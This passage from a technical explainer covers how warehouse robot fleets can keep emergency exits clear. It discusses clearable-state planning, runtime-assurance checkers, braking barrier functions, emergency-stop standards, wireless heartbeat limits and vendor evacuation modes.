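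Their exact condition depends on *r*, the radius of the largest robot. Any two endpoints must be joined by a path whose centre line stays at least *r* from the walls and at least 2*r* from every other endpoint. The robots in their tests had a radius of 50 centimetres, so the centre line had to stay at least 50 centimetres from the walls and 1 metre from every other endpoint. Car parks usually work this way, because drivers can reach each space without crossing another.

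The robots in this system plan their own routes, one at a time. A robot with a new task takes a shared record of all current routes. It finds the quickest route to its destination that avoids those routes, adds it to the record, and passes the record on.

This is guaranteed to work. Every route in the record ends at an endpoint, so at some time *t* all the other robots will be at rest. The new robot can safely stay where it is until *t*, because the others had to plan around its resting place. After *t* it can drive to its destination along a path that no resting robot blocks. So at least one route exists, and the search will find it or a quicker one.

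Čáp and colleagues compared their planning method with ORCA, in which each robot continually adjusts its speed and direction to avoid its neighbours. In simulations of a hall, a warehouse and an office, ORCA sometimes brought the robots to a standstill, most often in the office, where passages were narrow. With the planning method, the robots finished every task, and in the harder cases their trips were up to 48% faster.

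Not every site can meet the condition. According to Li and colleagues, warehouses with shelves in the middle and workstations around the edge may meet it. Sorting centres typically don't, because robots drop parcels into chutes spread over the whole floor and have to stop where other robots need to pass. Resting places also take up floor space. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) reports finding no earlier work on how to design well-formed layouts that make the best use of a site.

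### Reserving a way back

A planner can also reserve each robot a way back to its waiting place, as the NAVER LABS system does. That system plans the return together with the trips to the shelf and the workstation, and marks each of the three routes as occupied for its own period. If the robot can go straight from the workstation to its next job, the system drops the return trip and plans a new one from the end of that job.

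Reserving return trips matters even when robots rarely use them. Lehoux-Lebacque and colleagues repeated their simulations without the reservations, so the program looked for a way back only when a robot needed one. It failed to find a workable plan in 18 of 100 cases with two robots, 48 with three and 62 with four. A robot without a reservation can be trapped after a delivery because other robots have planned routes through every way out.

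These guarantees reduce throughput somewhat. Li and colleagues compared RHCR, which has no such guarantee, with two methods for well-formed layouts. One makes robots hold their destinations until they get a new task, and the other reserves a path to a resting place for each robot. The simulated warehouse was a grid of 33 by 46 cells.

| Robots | RHCR, tasks per time step | Holding destinations | Reserving return paths |
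|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.33 | 2.17 (6.8% lower) | 2.19 (6.0% lower) |
| 100 | 3.56 | 3.33 (6.3% lower) | 3.41 (4.2% lower) |
| 140 | 4.55 | 4.35 (4.3% lower) | 4.50 (1.1% lower) |

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to unnecessarily long paths. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guarantee, because RHCR also replans all the robots together, while the other methods replan only a few at a time. It does suggest that the guarantee reduces throughput by a few percent rather than a third, and in this test the loss was smallest with the largest fleet.

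Li and colleagues write that throughput can compete with a guarantee for every robot, and that they chose throughput. In their example, many robots drive across an intersection in one direction and a single robot has to cross in the other, so throughput is highest if the single robot waits forever.

Open-RMF has a simpler form of reservation. Before a robot leaves for a destination, the software checks whether the destination is free. If it isn't, the robot goes to a parking spot and queues in order of arrival. According to the documentation for Open-RMF's *rmf_reservation_node package*, the robots should never deadlock if each floor has at least as many parking spots as robots. Operators have to switch the function on, according to ROSCon's *OpenRMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large Scale Robot Fleets*.

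### Why a finished task doesn't mean a clear exit

Well-formed layouts and reserved return paths guarantee that robots eventually finish their tasks, but people leaving a burning building need the robots out of the way within seconds, wherever the robots are when the alarm sounds.

Čáp and colleagues prove that a robot given a task reaches its destination within *n* × *L* seconds, where *n* is the number of robots and *L* is the longest possible trip, in seconds, when the floor is empty. For twenty robots and a longest trip of 60 seconds, the limit is 20 minutes. Most trips are much quicker, but the proof does not guarantee a shorter time. It also assumes that nobody interrupts a robot once it has started a task, whereas an alarm has to interrupt robots.

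Reserved return paths have a similar gap. Suppose a robot is 90 seconds from its workstation when the alarm sounds. Its reserved return path starts at the workstation, and the reservation doesn't begin for another 90 seconds. The aisle the robot needs now may be reserved for another robot.

The location of the resting places matters too, because a well-formed layout can have an endpoint next to a fire door. An engineer could extend the definition by listing each emergency exit as an endpoint that no robot ever drives to. Every other endpoint must then have a path to each exit that stays clear of resting robots. For the robots in Čáp and colleagues' tests, this path would be at least 1 metre wide, and the engineer would have to use a larger figure if the fire code requires a wider route. This protects people once the robots are at rest, but it does not limit how long the robots take to reach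 their resting places.

To guarantee that people can leave, the planner therefore needs refuge bays away from the escape routes, a deadline, and a way to reach the bays at any moment of the working day.

### Arrangements that the fleet can clear in time

A clearable state is an arrangement of the fleet from which every robot can reach its own refuge bay within a set time. Under the strongest of the five rules, the planner rejects any plan that would put the fleet in a state that is not clearable, even for one step.

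Suppose three robots have the following travel times to three free bays, and the deadline is 15 seconds.

| Robot | Bay A | Bay B | Bay C | Bays within 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 6 s | 9 s | 30 s | A, B |
| R2 | 7 s | 25 s | 28 s | A |
| R3 | 20 s | 12 s | 14 s | B, C |

Sending R1 to its nearest bay, A, leaves R2 with journeys of 25 or 28 seconds, both too long. If R1 goes to B, R2 to A and R3 to C, the journeys take 9, 7 and 14 seconds and all three robots arrive in time. No other assignment works, because A is the only bay R2 can reach in time, which leaves B for R1 and C for R3.

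Mathematicians call this a matching problem. Each robot is linked to every bay it can reach within the deadline, and the task is to pick links so that each robot has one and no bay has two. A program can assign bays one robot at a time. It first gives A to R1. R2 also needs A, so the program checks whether R1 could use another bay. R1 can move to B, so R2 gets A. The program tries B first for R3, but B is now taken, so it assigns C, which is free. If no such chain of moves makes room for a robot, then no assignment can give every robot its own bay.

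Three robots and three bays have only 6 possible assignments, but twenty robots and twenty bays have about 2.4 billion billion. *Solving Multi-Agent Multi-Goal Path Finding Problems in Polynomial Time* (2025) avoids trying them all by using an assignment step whose computing time grows with the cube of the problem size. This step can minimize either the total or the longest travel time. An evacuation needs to minimize the longest, because every robot must be clear by the deadline. If two robots take 2 and 17 seconds under one assignment and 14 seconds each under another, the first assignment has the lower total but misses a 15-second deadline.

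A simpler policy is to send each robot to the nearest free bay. Open-RMF's change log for February 2026 records a fix so that the reservation system "always assigns nearest goal during Emergency Pullover". Under this policy, the three robots above would all reach a bay in time only if they asked for one in the order R2, R1, R3, which is one of six possible orders. In a building with plenty of bays, the nearest one will usually do, and the policy is quick and easy to check.

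Now suppose bay C is occupied. Only A and B are left for the three robots, so no assignment works, and the planner must not enter that state. If a fourth robot requests to wait in C during a quiet period, the planner has to reject the request, even if the robot would be safe there and C is the best place for its next job. The planner could approve the request later, once one of the other three robots has moved within 15 seconds of a fourth bay.

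The planner controls where robots go, but it can't stop a worker from leaving a pallet in bay C. If that happens, the fleet can no longer get clear in time, even though no robot has moved. An operator can prepare for this by requiring that the fleet still be able to get clear in time after losing any one bay. The program then repeats the test once for each bay. The three robots would fail it, because they need all three bays.

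The rule also limits where robots can go. In a 60-metre aisle with refuge bays only at its ends, robots that drive at 1 metre per second and have a 15-second deadline can use the first and last 15 metres but not the middle 30. The operator has to build a bay halfway along, accept a longer deadline or give up the shelves in the middle. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much the clearable-state rule reduces throughput. The reduction could exceed the few percent that Li and colleagues found for reserved paths, because the rule restricts robots throughout their trips.

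Such a strict rule cannot on its own trap the fleet by forbidding every possible move. From any clearable state, the robots can follow the plan that takes them to their bays. Each step of that plan shortens the time they still need to get there, so every state on the way is clearable too.

The rule doesn't prevent a fleet from repeatedly returning to its bays without ever delivering anything. Preventing this requires another condition, similar to the one for well-formed layouts. When all the other robots are in their bays, each robot must be able to make its trip without leaving the clearable states. In the worst case, the fleet can then finish its tasks one robot at a time, although throughput would be very low.

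### Collision-free routes to the bays

The matching test uses each robot's travel time on an empty floor. In the example, R1 might be standing in a narrow aisle between R2 and bay A. The assignment would still satisfy the test, but R2 couldn't get past R1. A state is clearable only if the robots can also complete their journeys by the same deadline without colliding.

Because any robot can use any bay, if R1 is in R2's way, R1 can drive on to A itself and R2 can take another bay, if there is one within reach. Two robots that would need to swap places can stay where they are and exchange destinations. Yu and LaValle (2012), in *Multi-agent Path Planning and Network Flow*, showed that planning for interchangeable destinations amounts to a network flow problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

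The program makes one copy of the map for every time step up to the deadline. It links each place in one copy to the same place and its neighbours in the next, and allows at most one robot through each place in each copy. It then calculates how many robots can flow from their current positions in the first copy to refuge bays in the last. If that number equals the size of the fleet, every robot can arrive in time without a collision, and the flow gives the routes.

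According to *Solving Simultaneous Target Assignment and Path Planning Efficiently with Time-Independent Execution* (2021), the computing time for one such test grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of robots, places and time steps. For 300 robots on the 948 open cells of Luo and colleagues' smaller warehouse, with a deadline of 15 steps, that product is about 4.3 million, which a modern processor can handle quickly. But a plan for the next 20 steps passes through 20 states, and testing them all raises the figure to about 85 million. The planner may also compare many plans before choosing one.

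Without a deadline, the test would be nearly worthless, because interchangeable robots can always clear the floor eventually. Yu and LaValle prove that such robots can always reach their destinations within *n* + *V* − 1 steps, where *n* is the number of robots and *V* the number of places. For the same warehouse, that limit is 1,247 steps, or almost 21 minutes at one second per step.

If each robot has its own bay, as with the waiting places in the NAVER LABS system, the planner again faces the NP-hard problem of ordinary path finding. *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Deadlines* (2018) studies robots with fixed destinations and a common deadline, and gives the example of moving as many robots as possible into a shelter before a disaster. Interchangeable bays avoid the NP-hard problem, which is a practical reason to make every bay large enough for any robot.

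Even the flow calculation is often slow on large maps, as *Polynomial-time Configuration Generator for Connected Unlabeled Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025) points out, and researchers have developed faster methods that may miss the best solution. Their errors don't compromise safety here, because any plan they find that clears the floor within the deadline shows that the state is clearable. When they find no such plan, the state may still be clearable, in which case the planner has rejected a good plan and lost some throughput.

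The planner can also save work by running the matching test first. If no assignment meets the deadline on an empty floor, none will meet it with traffic, so the planner can reject the state at once. It can keep the last clearance plan and check whether it still works after a small change. PUSH uses a similar idea in ordinary traffic, where it can always fall back on a robot's previous path.

All of these calculations leave out acceleration and braking. Lehoux-Lebacque and colleagues simulated 100 scenarios in which four robots followed plans with the same omission. Every scenario ended in a collision within 5 minutes, and some ended within the first 10 seconds, before the 15-second deadline in the example. A clearance test should therefore use travel times measured on loaded robots, including the time to brake, turn and put down a shelf.

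The test also depends on knowing the robots' current positions. Open-RMF's documentation lists a known issue in which the reservation software has no record of where the robots are after a start-up without an idle task. The recommended workaround is to send each robot on one trip first. A fleet manager that enforces clearable states should treat the fleet as not clearable until every robot has reported its position. An error in the planner could still cause any of the five rules to fail, which is a reason to enforce the most important limits outside the planner.

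## A safety layer that can stop the fleet and overrule the planner

A safety layer is hardware and software, separate from the planner, that can block or replace the planner's commands. In a robot fleet, it can combine an automatic checker that tests each movement command before a robot carries it out with an emergency stop that lets a person halt robots if the automatic systems fail.

### Why a rule inside the planner is not enough

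A rule in the planner is reliable only if the planner's code and map are both correct. A bug in the code that compares routes with exit zones can cause the planner to send a robot through a zone that is correctly marked on its map. If builders move a fire door and nobody updates the map, even correct code can protect the wrong area.

Tuning can weaken a rule too. Even a hard constraint may be a setting in a file that engineers edit to make the fleet run faster. An engineer who switches off a zone to test a shorter route may forget to switch it back on.

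A second check catches these errors only if it doesn't share their cause. If the checker reads the same map file as the planner, an outdated map gives both the same wrong information. Running the same program on two computers doesn't help against a design fault, because both copies contain it. The usual remedy, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), is to use different algorithms or sensors so that the two systems share fewer faults.

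The checker can also fail along with the computer it runs on. In an example from *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), an operating system fault crashes the checker or the fallback controller, and the machine loses its protection. A fleet operator takes this risk by installing the checker on the same server as the fleet manager.

*Certified Control* (2021), a paper on driverless cars, says that a monitor can be trusted only if it is isolated from the rest of the system and its check is sufficient to ensure safety. A monitor that tests only the centre point of each robot could meet the first condition by running on its own computer with its own map, but fail the second because it could let a wide robot extend into an exit zone.

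### Runtime assurance

Engineers call this protection runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a system saved an American F-16 in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft went into a dive. The ground-collision system calculated that a crash was close, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

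In a fleet, the planner takes the place of the pilot. On the nine-cell grid, with an emergency exit at B1, a faulty planner might order robot a to drive from A1 to B1. The safety layer would handle the order as follows:

1. The planner sends the proposed move to the checker, not directly to the robot.
2. The checker calculates which floor area the robot would cover after the move, using the robot's measured position and its size.
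3. It compares that area with its own list of protected zones and finds B1 on the list.
4. A switch blocks the planner's command and sends a fallback command, which here is to stay in A1.
5. The checker records the rejected move and reports it to the planner, which has to find another route.

If the move had passed the test, the switch would have sent it on unchanged. The checker doesn't need information about why the planner chose a route or how many tasks it would complete. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this makes the checker easier to verify than the planner, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the planner. For a fleet, the verification holds only while the robots stay the same. If the operator buys heavier robots that need longer to brake, the checker's calculations are out of date.

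The test in step 3 has to look further ahead than the next position. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that currently break no rule from states that a controller can keep safe indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver can prevent the crash. Let x be the current state, u the planner's command and F(x, u) the state that follows. The checker passes u only if F(x, u) belongs to a safe set, meaning a set of permitted states that the fallback never leaves. Otherwise it applies the fallback, which keeps the next state in the safe set.

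Choosing a fallback is harder near exits than for a car approaching a wall. Stopping is usually a safe fallback against collisions, but if a rule lets robots cross B1 but not wait there, a robot that stops in B1 breaks the rule. The checker, like the planner, must therefore approve the whole crossing in advance. It also needs a fallback for a robot that is partway across, which would normally be to drive on to the free place on the far side.

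Runtime assurance can work at several levels of the same machine. Each robot's onboard scanner already provides a simple version. At a higher level, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether a command leaves a vehicle able to complete its mission, which includes staying out of restricted regions. For a fleet, a check at this level could reject a delivery before the robot sets off if the only route leads through a closed exit zone.

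### A condition for braking in time

Real robots move continuously, so the checker also has to limit their speed as they approach a zone. It can do this with a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones.

Take a robot driving straight towards an exit zone that it must not enter. Let d be its distance from the zone in metres, v its speed in metres per second and b its strongest braking. The robot needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so it can stop in time as long as

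h = 2bd − v² ≥ 0.

This is the safe set that Hobbs and colleagues derive for braking in front of an obstacle, with b equal to 1. To keep h from becoming negative, the checker limits how fast it can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh.

Here γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. When h is large, the robot may approach the zone quickly. As h gets closer to zero, the condition tightens, and at zero h may not fall at all. If a is the robot's acceleration, then dh/dt = −2v(a + b), and the condition becomes

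a ≤ γh/(2v) − b.

With v = 1.5 m/s, b = 1 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance from the zone | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 5.75 | 0.92 m/s² |
| 2.63 m | 3 | 0 (constant speed) |
| 2 m | 1.75 | −0.42 m/s² |
| 1.13 m | 0 | −1 m/s² (full braking) |

If the planner commands a steady 1.5 m/s, the checker does not change the command until the robot is 2.63 metres from the zone. From then on it brakes the robot, gently at first. At each moment it picks the permitted acceleration closest to the one the planner requested. A plain Simplex switch could let the robot continue at full speed until it is 1.13 metres from the zone and then brake at full strength, which would put more strain on the load and the wheels. A larger γ makes the barrier condition behave more like the switch.

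Full braking always satisfies the condition as long as h is not negative, so a single robot on a straight approach always has a permitted command. This holds only if b is the braking the robot can achieve on the actual floor with its actual load, and only if the robot starts outside the zone. If an operator draws a temporary exit zone around a robot already there, the robot needs a separate rule that lets it drive out.

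### The emergency stop

A checker can enforce only the rules engineers have given it. The emergency stop is for situations those rules may not cover, such as when a worker sees smoke coming from a robot or a colleague trapped under a shelf. International standards treat the emergency stop as a separate safety function. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), sets out the principles, and IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical requirements.

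Under ISO 13850, a single human action must trigger the emergency stop, which must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode. Pressing the button therefore overrides both the planner and the checker. The standard also requires a design in which nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing the button. Someone who sees a robot pushing a colleague against a rack shouldn't have to work out whether another robot is passing a fire door and would block it if stopped.

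After an emergency stop, the machines must stay stopped until a person deliberately resets the function, and start commands must have no effect until then. Under IEC 60204-1, quoted in ABB's *sf emergencystop*, the reset "shall not restart the machinery but only permit restarting". Separating the reset from the restart gives someone time to check that nobody is still between the robots.

IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes. In category 0, the system cuts power to the motors immediately. In category 1, the machine brakes under control and loses power once it has stopped. In category 2, it brakes the same way but keeps its power. An emergency stop uses category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment. Category 1 may be better for a robot carrying a tall shelf, because a sudden stop could tip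 the load.

A category 2 stop would suit a robot that the checker is holding for a few seconds outside an exit zone. It would also let a robot stopped in a doorway drive out later. But Eaton, which makes emergency-stop equipment, warns against using category 2 to switch machines off in dangerous situations, because a fault can start a powered motor moving again.

In ISO 13850, a stop button's span of control is the set of machines it stops. By default, the span covers the whole machine. A designer may divide it if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Spans may overlap, but people at each button must be able to tell what it stops.

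A fixed machine always belongs to the same span, but a robot can drive from one span to another. If two halls with one stop button each are joined by a doorway, a robot in the doorway should respond to both buttons. A robot further in should respond only to the button for its own hall, so the system must know where the robot is. If its recorded position is ten seconds old, pressing the button may stop the other robots in the hall but miss the one that has just come in. Using a single span for the whole fleet avoids this error, but each button then also stops robots far from the danger, some of which may be in front of exits.

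ISO 13850 describes the emergency stop as a complement to other protective measures and forbids using it to replace them. An emergency stop button depends on somebody noticing the danger, so it does nothing about a robot that parks in front of a fire door at night, when the building is nearly empty.

### Isolating one area instead of stopping everything

Stopping the whole fleet for a local fault greatly reduces throughput. In *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026) propose isolating the affected area as a "dead zone" while robots elsewhere keep working. In their simplest version, a robot whose route crosses the zone drives in and stops inside. In another, robots still outside the zone always detour counterclockwise around its edge.

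The simulation had 15 robots on a grid of 50 by 50 cells and ran for 1,000 time steps, with a fault at a random moment in the first third of the run. The fleet finished about 50 jobs with a full stop and about 210 with the simplest version of the dead zone. The comparison favours the dead zone because the simulated stop lasted until the end of the run, whereas somebody in a real warehouse might reset it after ten minutes.

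Guaranteeing that the detouring robots never collided reduced throughput much more. The proof requires the planner to keep robots 17 cells apart at all times, even when a fault covers only one cell. Only about five robots could then work at once, and they finished about 74 jobs. Cutting the distance to 4 cells raised this to about 160 jobs, but one of the 30 runs with 25 robots had a collision.

Dead zones could make a blocked exit worse. Robots inside the zone must stay there, because the system cannot assume that it still controls them. If someone marks a chemical spill in front of a fire door as a dead zone, a robot already at the door stays put, and in the simplest version others drive in. The detour doesn't solve this, because the proof that it works only covers zones that robots can drive all the way around, and a zone at an exit is against a wall. An operator who uses dead zones would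 need a different rule for exits, such as stopping approaching robots well before they reach the door.

### Wired loops and wireless links

A traditional emergency stop is a loop of wire that carries current through a closed contact in every button. Pressing any button breaks the circuit and stops the machines. They also stop if a forklift cuts the cable. This works well for conveyors and robot arms. A mobile robot can have a wired button on its own body, but it can't trail a cable, so a button on the wall has to signal it by radio.

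An emergency stop is safer if the robots need a repeated signal to keep running. A transmitter sends each robot a message several times a second confirming that it may run, and pressing the stop button ends the messages. The robot stops when it has missed a set number of them, so interference, a dead transmitter battery or a broken antenna also stops it. If the button sent a stop message instead, interference could block the message and the robot would keep driving.

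A table of IEC 60204-1 clauses reproduced by the compliance site Certifico refers readers to a separate standard, IEC 62745, for "cableless control", such as control by radio. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if they detect no validation signal within a specified time. It also prohibits designs in which a failed wireless connection creates a hazard.

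Under that requirement, a robot that loses its signal in front of an emergency exit has to stop there, which blocks the exit. Wireless links also drop messages in normal operation, so the engineer has to decide how long a robot can go without a signal before it must stop.

### How many missed messages should stop a robot?

In a hypothetical fleet, a transmitter sends each robot a message every 0.1 seconds, and a robot brakes after missing three in a row. At 1.5 m/s, it travels up to 0.45 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 1 m/s² takes another 1.5²/2 = 1.125 metres, so the robot stops within about 1.6 metres.

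If the link loses 1% of messages at random and independently, the chance of losing three particular messages in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. A fleet of 40 robots receives 40 × 36,000 = 1.44 million messages an hour, so it has about 1.4 false stops an hour. If robots wait for five missed messages before stopping, the chance falls to one in ten billion.

| Missed messages before braking | Distance to a standstill | False stops in a fleet of 40 |
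|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 m | About 140 an hour |
| 3 | 1.58 m | About 1.4 an hour |
| 4 | 1.73 m | One in 3 days |
| 5 | 1.88 m | One in 290 days |

On these figures, five is the better choice for a fleet that works around the clock. Compared with three, it adds 0.3 metres to the stopping distance but almost eliminates false stops.

But real losses come in bursts. A robot that drives behind a steel rack can lose every message until it comes out. If the same 1% of messages disappear in one-second blackouts, each robot has 36 blackouts an hour and the fleet has 1,440. Each blackout removes ten messages in a row, so a limit of five causes as many false stops as a limit of three. Even if only a hundredth of the losses came in such blackouts, the fleet would still have about 14 false stops an hour at either setting. To keep running through a one-second blackout, a robot would have to wait for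 11 missed messages before stopping, and its stopping distance would grow to about 2.8 metres.

To choose the limit, an operator needs to know how long gaps in the wireless connection last, not just the average loss rate. Someone has to measure them by driving robots through the building with the racks full. Adding another access point behind the steel rack may help more than raising the limit.

A robot can also start braking early and speed up again if the link returns. In the one-second blackout, it would begin to brake after three missed messages and slow to about 0.7 m/s before the next message arrived. This doesn't lengthen the stopping distance after a real press, provided that the transmitter stays silent from the press until somebody resets it. EUR-Lex's text allows a machine in automatic mode to restart by itself after a stoppage if this creates no hazard, which leaves room for such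 a recovery. A stop triggered by a person still needs a manual reset.

The number of robots that stop also affects how often exits are blocked. If each of four exit zones is occupied by a robot 5% of the time, an average of 0.2 of the 40 robots are in an exit zone at any moment. Suppose three misses trigger a stop. If only the robot that lost its link stops, a robot will stop in an exit zone about once every six days. If one lost link freezes the whole fleet, a freeze will leave a robot in at least one exit zone about every four hours. The safety layer should therefore handle the loss of one robot's link separately from an emergency stop for the whole fleet.

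### Keeping the safety layer out of the optimizer's reach

Putting the checker on a separate computer protects it from crashes, but a program or person may still be able to change its settings. To prevent the optimizer from interfering with the safety layer, an operator has to separate three kinds of authority: over protected zones, over stops, and over restarts.

The planner needs to read the protected zones but should not be able to edit them. The same applies to any program that adjusts how the planner scores routes or redesigns the shelf layout. The checker should keep its own copy of the zones, compare it with the planner's map, and raise an alert if they differ. Floor workers can be allowed to add a temporary zone, but only someone who is responsible for fire safety and whose performance isn't measured in tasks per hour should be able to remove or shrink one.

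Stops should be easy to trigger from many places. The fleet manager, the checker, the fire alarm and anyone near a button can all request one. The signal must reach the robots without passing through the fleet manager, because a crash there could block it.

The fleet manager should not be able to cancel a stop, because a program built to maximize throughput would then control the one function meant to override it. A person should reset the stop after inspecting the area, and the fleet manager should be able to send new routes only after the reset.

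The text on EUR-Lex contains similar rules. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings where a change could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. A remote supervisor of autonomous machines may only stop them, start them or move them to a safe position, and only with a view of the machine and its working area. The machine must record interventions in its safety-critical software so that an inspector can see later that someone has changed it.

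Even with these permissions in place, an optimizer can affect safety through behaviour the checker allows. If a rule bans stopping in the exit zone, a planner seeking the fastest permitted plan may line up waiting robots along the zone's edge. The checker would allow this, although people might have trouble reaching the zone. If a rule allows ten seconds in the zone, robots may regularly use nine. Whoever draws the zones has to include the approach to the exit, and should look at where robots actually stand after each major change to the planner.

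### Pressure to relax the checker

The optimizer can also influence the checker through the people who read its results. In the forty-robot warehouse, keeping every robot on the detour reduces throughput by about 29 trips an hour, or roughly 230 in an eight-hour shift. A manager sees that loss every day, but the benefit appears only in an emergency, which may never happen during that manager's time in the job. After a bad quarter, the manager might shrink the protected zone by half a metre, without any software altering the checker.

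False alarms add to the pressure. When the US Air Force developed a system to stop F-16s from hitting the ground, one pilot suggested that pilots would probably switch it off after a single unnecessary pull-up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. To find out what counted as interference, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these flights they determined that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before it is too late to avoid the ground.

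The designers also gave pilots an off switch and a mode with smaller safety margins, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust. This is a serious argument for letting people override a safety system, because a system they accept protects them more than a stricter one they disable. The argument applies poorly to emergency exits, because a warehouse manager who relaxes the checker is mostly risking other people's lives, while a pilot who switches off the protection is risking his own life and aircraft.

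Fleet operators can still learn from the F-16 how to avoid needless interventions. If the planner follows the same exit rules as the checker, it will rarely propose a move that the checker would reject. Operators can then see that the throughput lost on the detour results from keeping the exit clear, not from a fault in the safety layer. A sudden rise in rejected moves would point to a bug or to two maps that no longer match, and engineers could fix the cause without loosening the rule.

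Technicians sometimes have to move a robot while a protective device is off, for example after its scanner has broken in a doorway. The text on EUR-Lex allows this only if the machine disables all its other operating modes and runs hazardous functions only while somebody keeps a control pressed. A technician can then move the broken robot out of the doorway without anyone having a general switch for turning off protective devices.

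### When the checker causes a deadlock

A checker can apply every rule correctly and still bring robots to a standstill. For example, two robots may meet in an aisle one robot wide that runs past an emergency exit. They wait on opposite sides of the exit zone, and each needs to cross to the other side. The checker lets a robot enter the zone only if the space beyond it is free, so it rejects both moves. If the planner doesn't receive the reason, it may send the same two commands again, and the checker will reject them again. The exit zone stays clear, but a queue builds up behind each robot and may reach another exit.

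A known weakness of barrier conditions is that those for several robots can conflict. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) offers a way to detect these conflicts and to tell whether dividing the work of avoidance differently would resolve them. It guarantees that the robots have a permitted command, but not that they finish their tasks. It does not cover deadlock, in which a robot can stand still forever while satisfying every barrier condition.

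*MA-SafeDiffuser* (2026) adds remedies to the barriers, including treating the two robots in a pair unequally, so that they don't both give way at once, and requiring progress towards a waypoint, such as the end of a corridor. *OpenRing* (2026) aims for deadlock-free execution under any planner on floors with one-way lanes. One-way traffic would have kept robots a and b from meeting head-on, but an operator can use it only where there is another route back.

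A stronger remedy is for the checker to accept a move only if it leaves the robots a way out. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) does this for robots with different abilities. A barrier-based program proposes the next command, and a second test certifies that the command the robots finally carry out still leaves them a backup manoeuvre. The proof shows that this remains possible from one update to the next if the robots start in suitable states and each pair can still recover when the two come near each other. The planner has to help meet the last condition by not bringing robots together where neither can back out.

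For exits, the fallback would be a plan for moving the robots into the refuge bays, which exists whenever the fleet is in a clearable state. Finding such a plan takes a large calculation, and a checker that did it would be nearly as complicated as the planner. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that avoids this. The system checks the fallback controller's output while it is running, so nobody has to prove in advance that the controller is safe. The paper applies the method to groups of robots and to simulated F-16s, whose controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

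In a fleet, the planner would send a clearance plan with each proposed move. The checker would confirm that the plan starts from the state after the move, that no robots collide and that all of them reach a bay by the deadline. For 300 robots and 15 time steps, it would check 4,500 positions and the moves between them, which is far less work than searching for a plan. If the new plan fails, the robots don't carry out the move and still have the last plan that passed.

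A faulty planner could then no longer trap the robots, as long as they follow the stored plan accurately and nothing blocks the way. However, one bad plan may send all 300 robots to their bays and halt deliveries. If this happened every week, managers would want a less strict checker. The operator can make such stops less frequent by giving the planner a few seconds to submit another plan, provided that the robots can safely wait where they are.

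The stored plan also works only if the robots keep moving, but an emergency stop overrides every other function. If someone presses the button while the fleet is clearing an exit, the robots stop, including any still in the doorway.

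## Clearing the exits when the alarm sounds

Fleet systems differ in how they clear exits after an alarm. Open-RMF and Mobile Industrial Robots' MiR Fleet both send robots to parking places. Magazino's warehouse picking robots have a mode that stops them where they are and releases their brakes so that people can push them aside.

### From the alarm panel to the parked robot

Smoke detectors and call points usually report to a central panel, which can pass an alarm signal to other equipment such as lifts and fire doors. To clear a fleet, the fleet manager must also receive the signal and then find a parking place and a route for each robot.

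Open-RMF sends the alarm as a message to its fleet adapters, the programs that connect it to each maker's robots. Robots with "full control" adapters, which accept routes from Open-RMF, then drive to the nearest parking spot that counts as safe. The developers added this response, which they call an emergency pullover, in September 2020, according to the Robot Operating System (ROS) *Changelog for package rmf_fleet_adapter* (2025).

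In MiR Fleet, an operator draws evacuation zones on the map and can clear one zone or all of them from the screen. According to Mobile Industrial Robots' *Reference guide MiRFleet* (2019), all robots then leave the selected zones for the nearest evacuation positions. The software stops their missions, so they don't finish deliveries first. The site needs at least one evacuation position per robot. This guarantees enough places, but some robots may still be unable to reach one in time. The matching test for clearable states checks whether every robot can. The version history in Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR Fleet PC Getting Started* (2021) lists an updated section on evacuation zones, so newer software may differ in the details.

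A person has to start the 2019 procedure from a screen, and may already be leaving the building. But other programs can use every function in the interface, so an integrator can have the alarm panel start the evacuation. *AI Automation Smart Fire Alarm Module*, from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), describes a module that does this. The module is from a partner company, and MiR disclaims responsibility for it. It has one digital input, so it can register an alarm but not which part of the building is on fire. It connects by Ethernet cable or Wi-Fi, and the cable is better because a lost wireless link could keep the alarm from reaching the fleet manager.

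Magazino's fire alarm mode doesn't need parking places. When a user presses the "Fire alarm" button in the control software and confirms, every robot in the zone finishes its current handling task, stops and releases its drive brakes, according to Magazino's *How to use the fire alarm in ARC*. The mode isn't connected to the warehouse's own fire alarm. It is off by default, and only some versions of the software include it.

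This design still works when the bays are full or traffic control has failed, but people have to move the robots out of the way. One worker can push a robot away from a door before anyone else arrives. If forty people are already coming through the corridor, that worker has to push the robot against the crowd or take it along with them.

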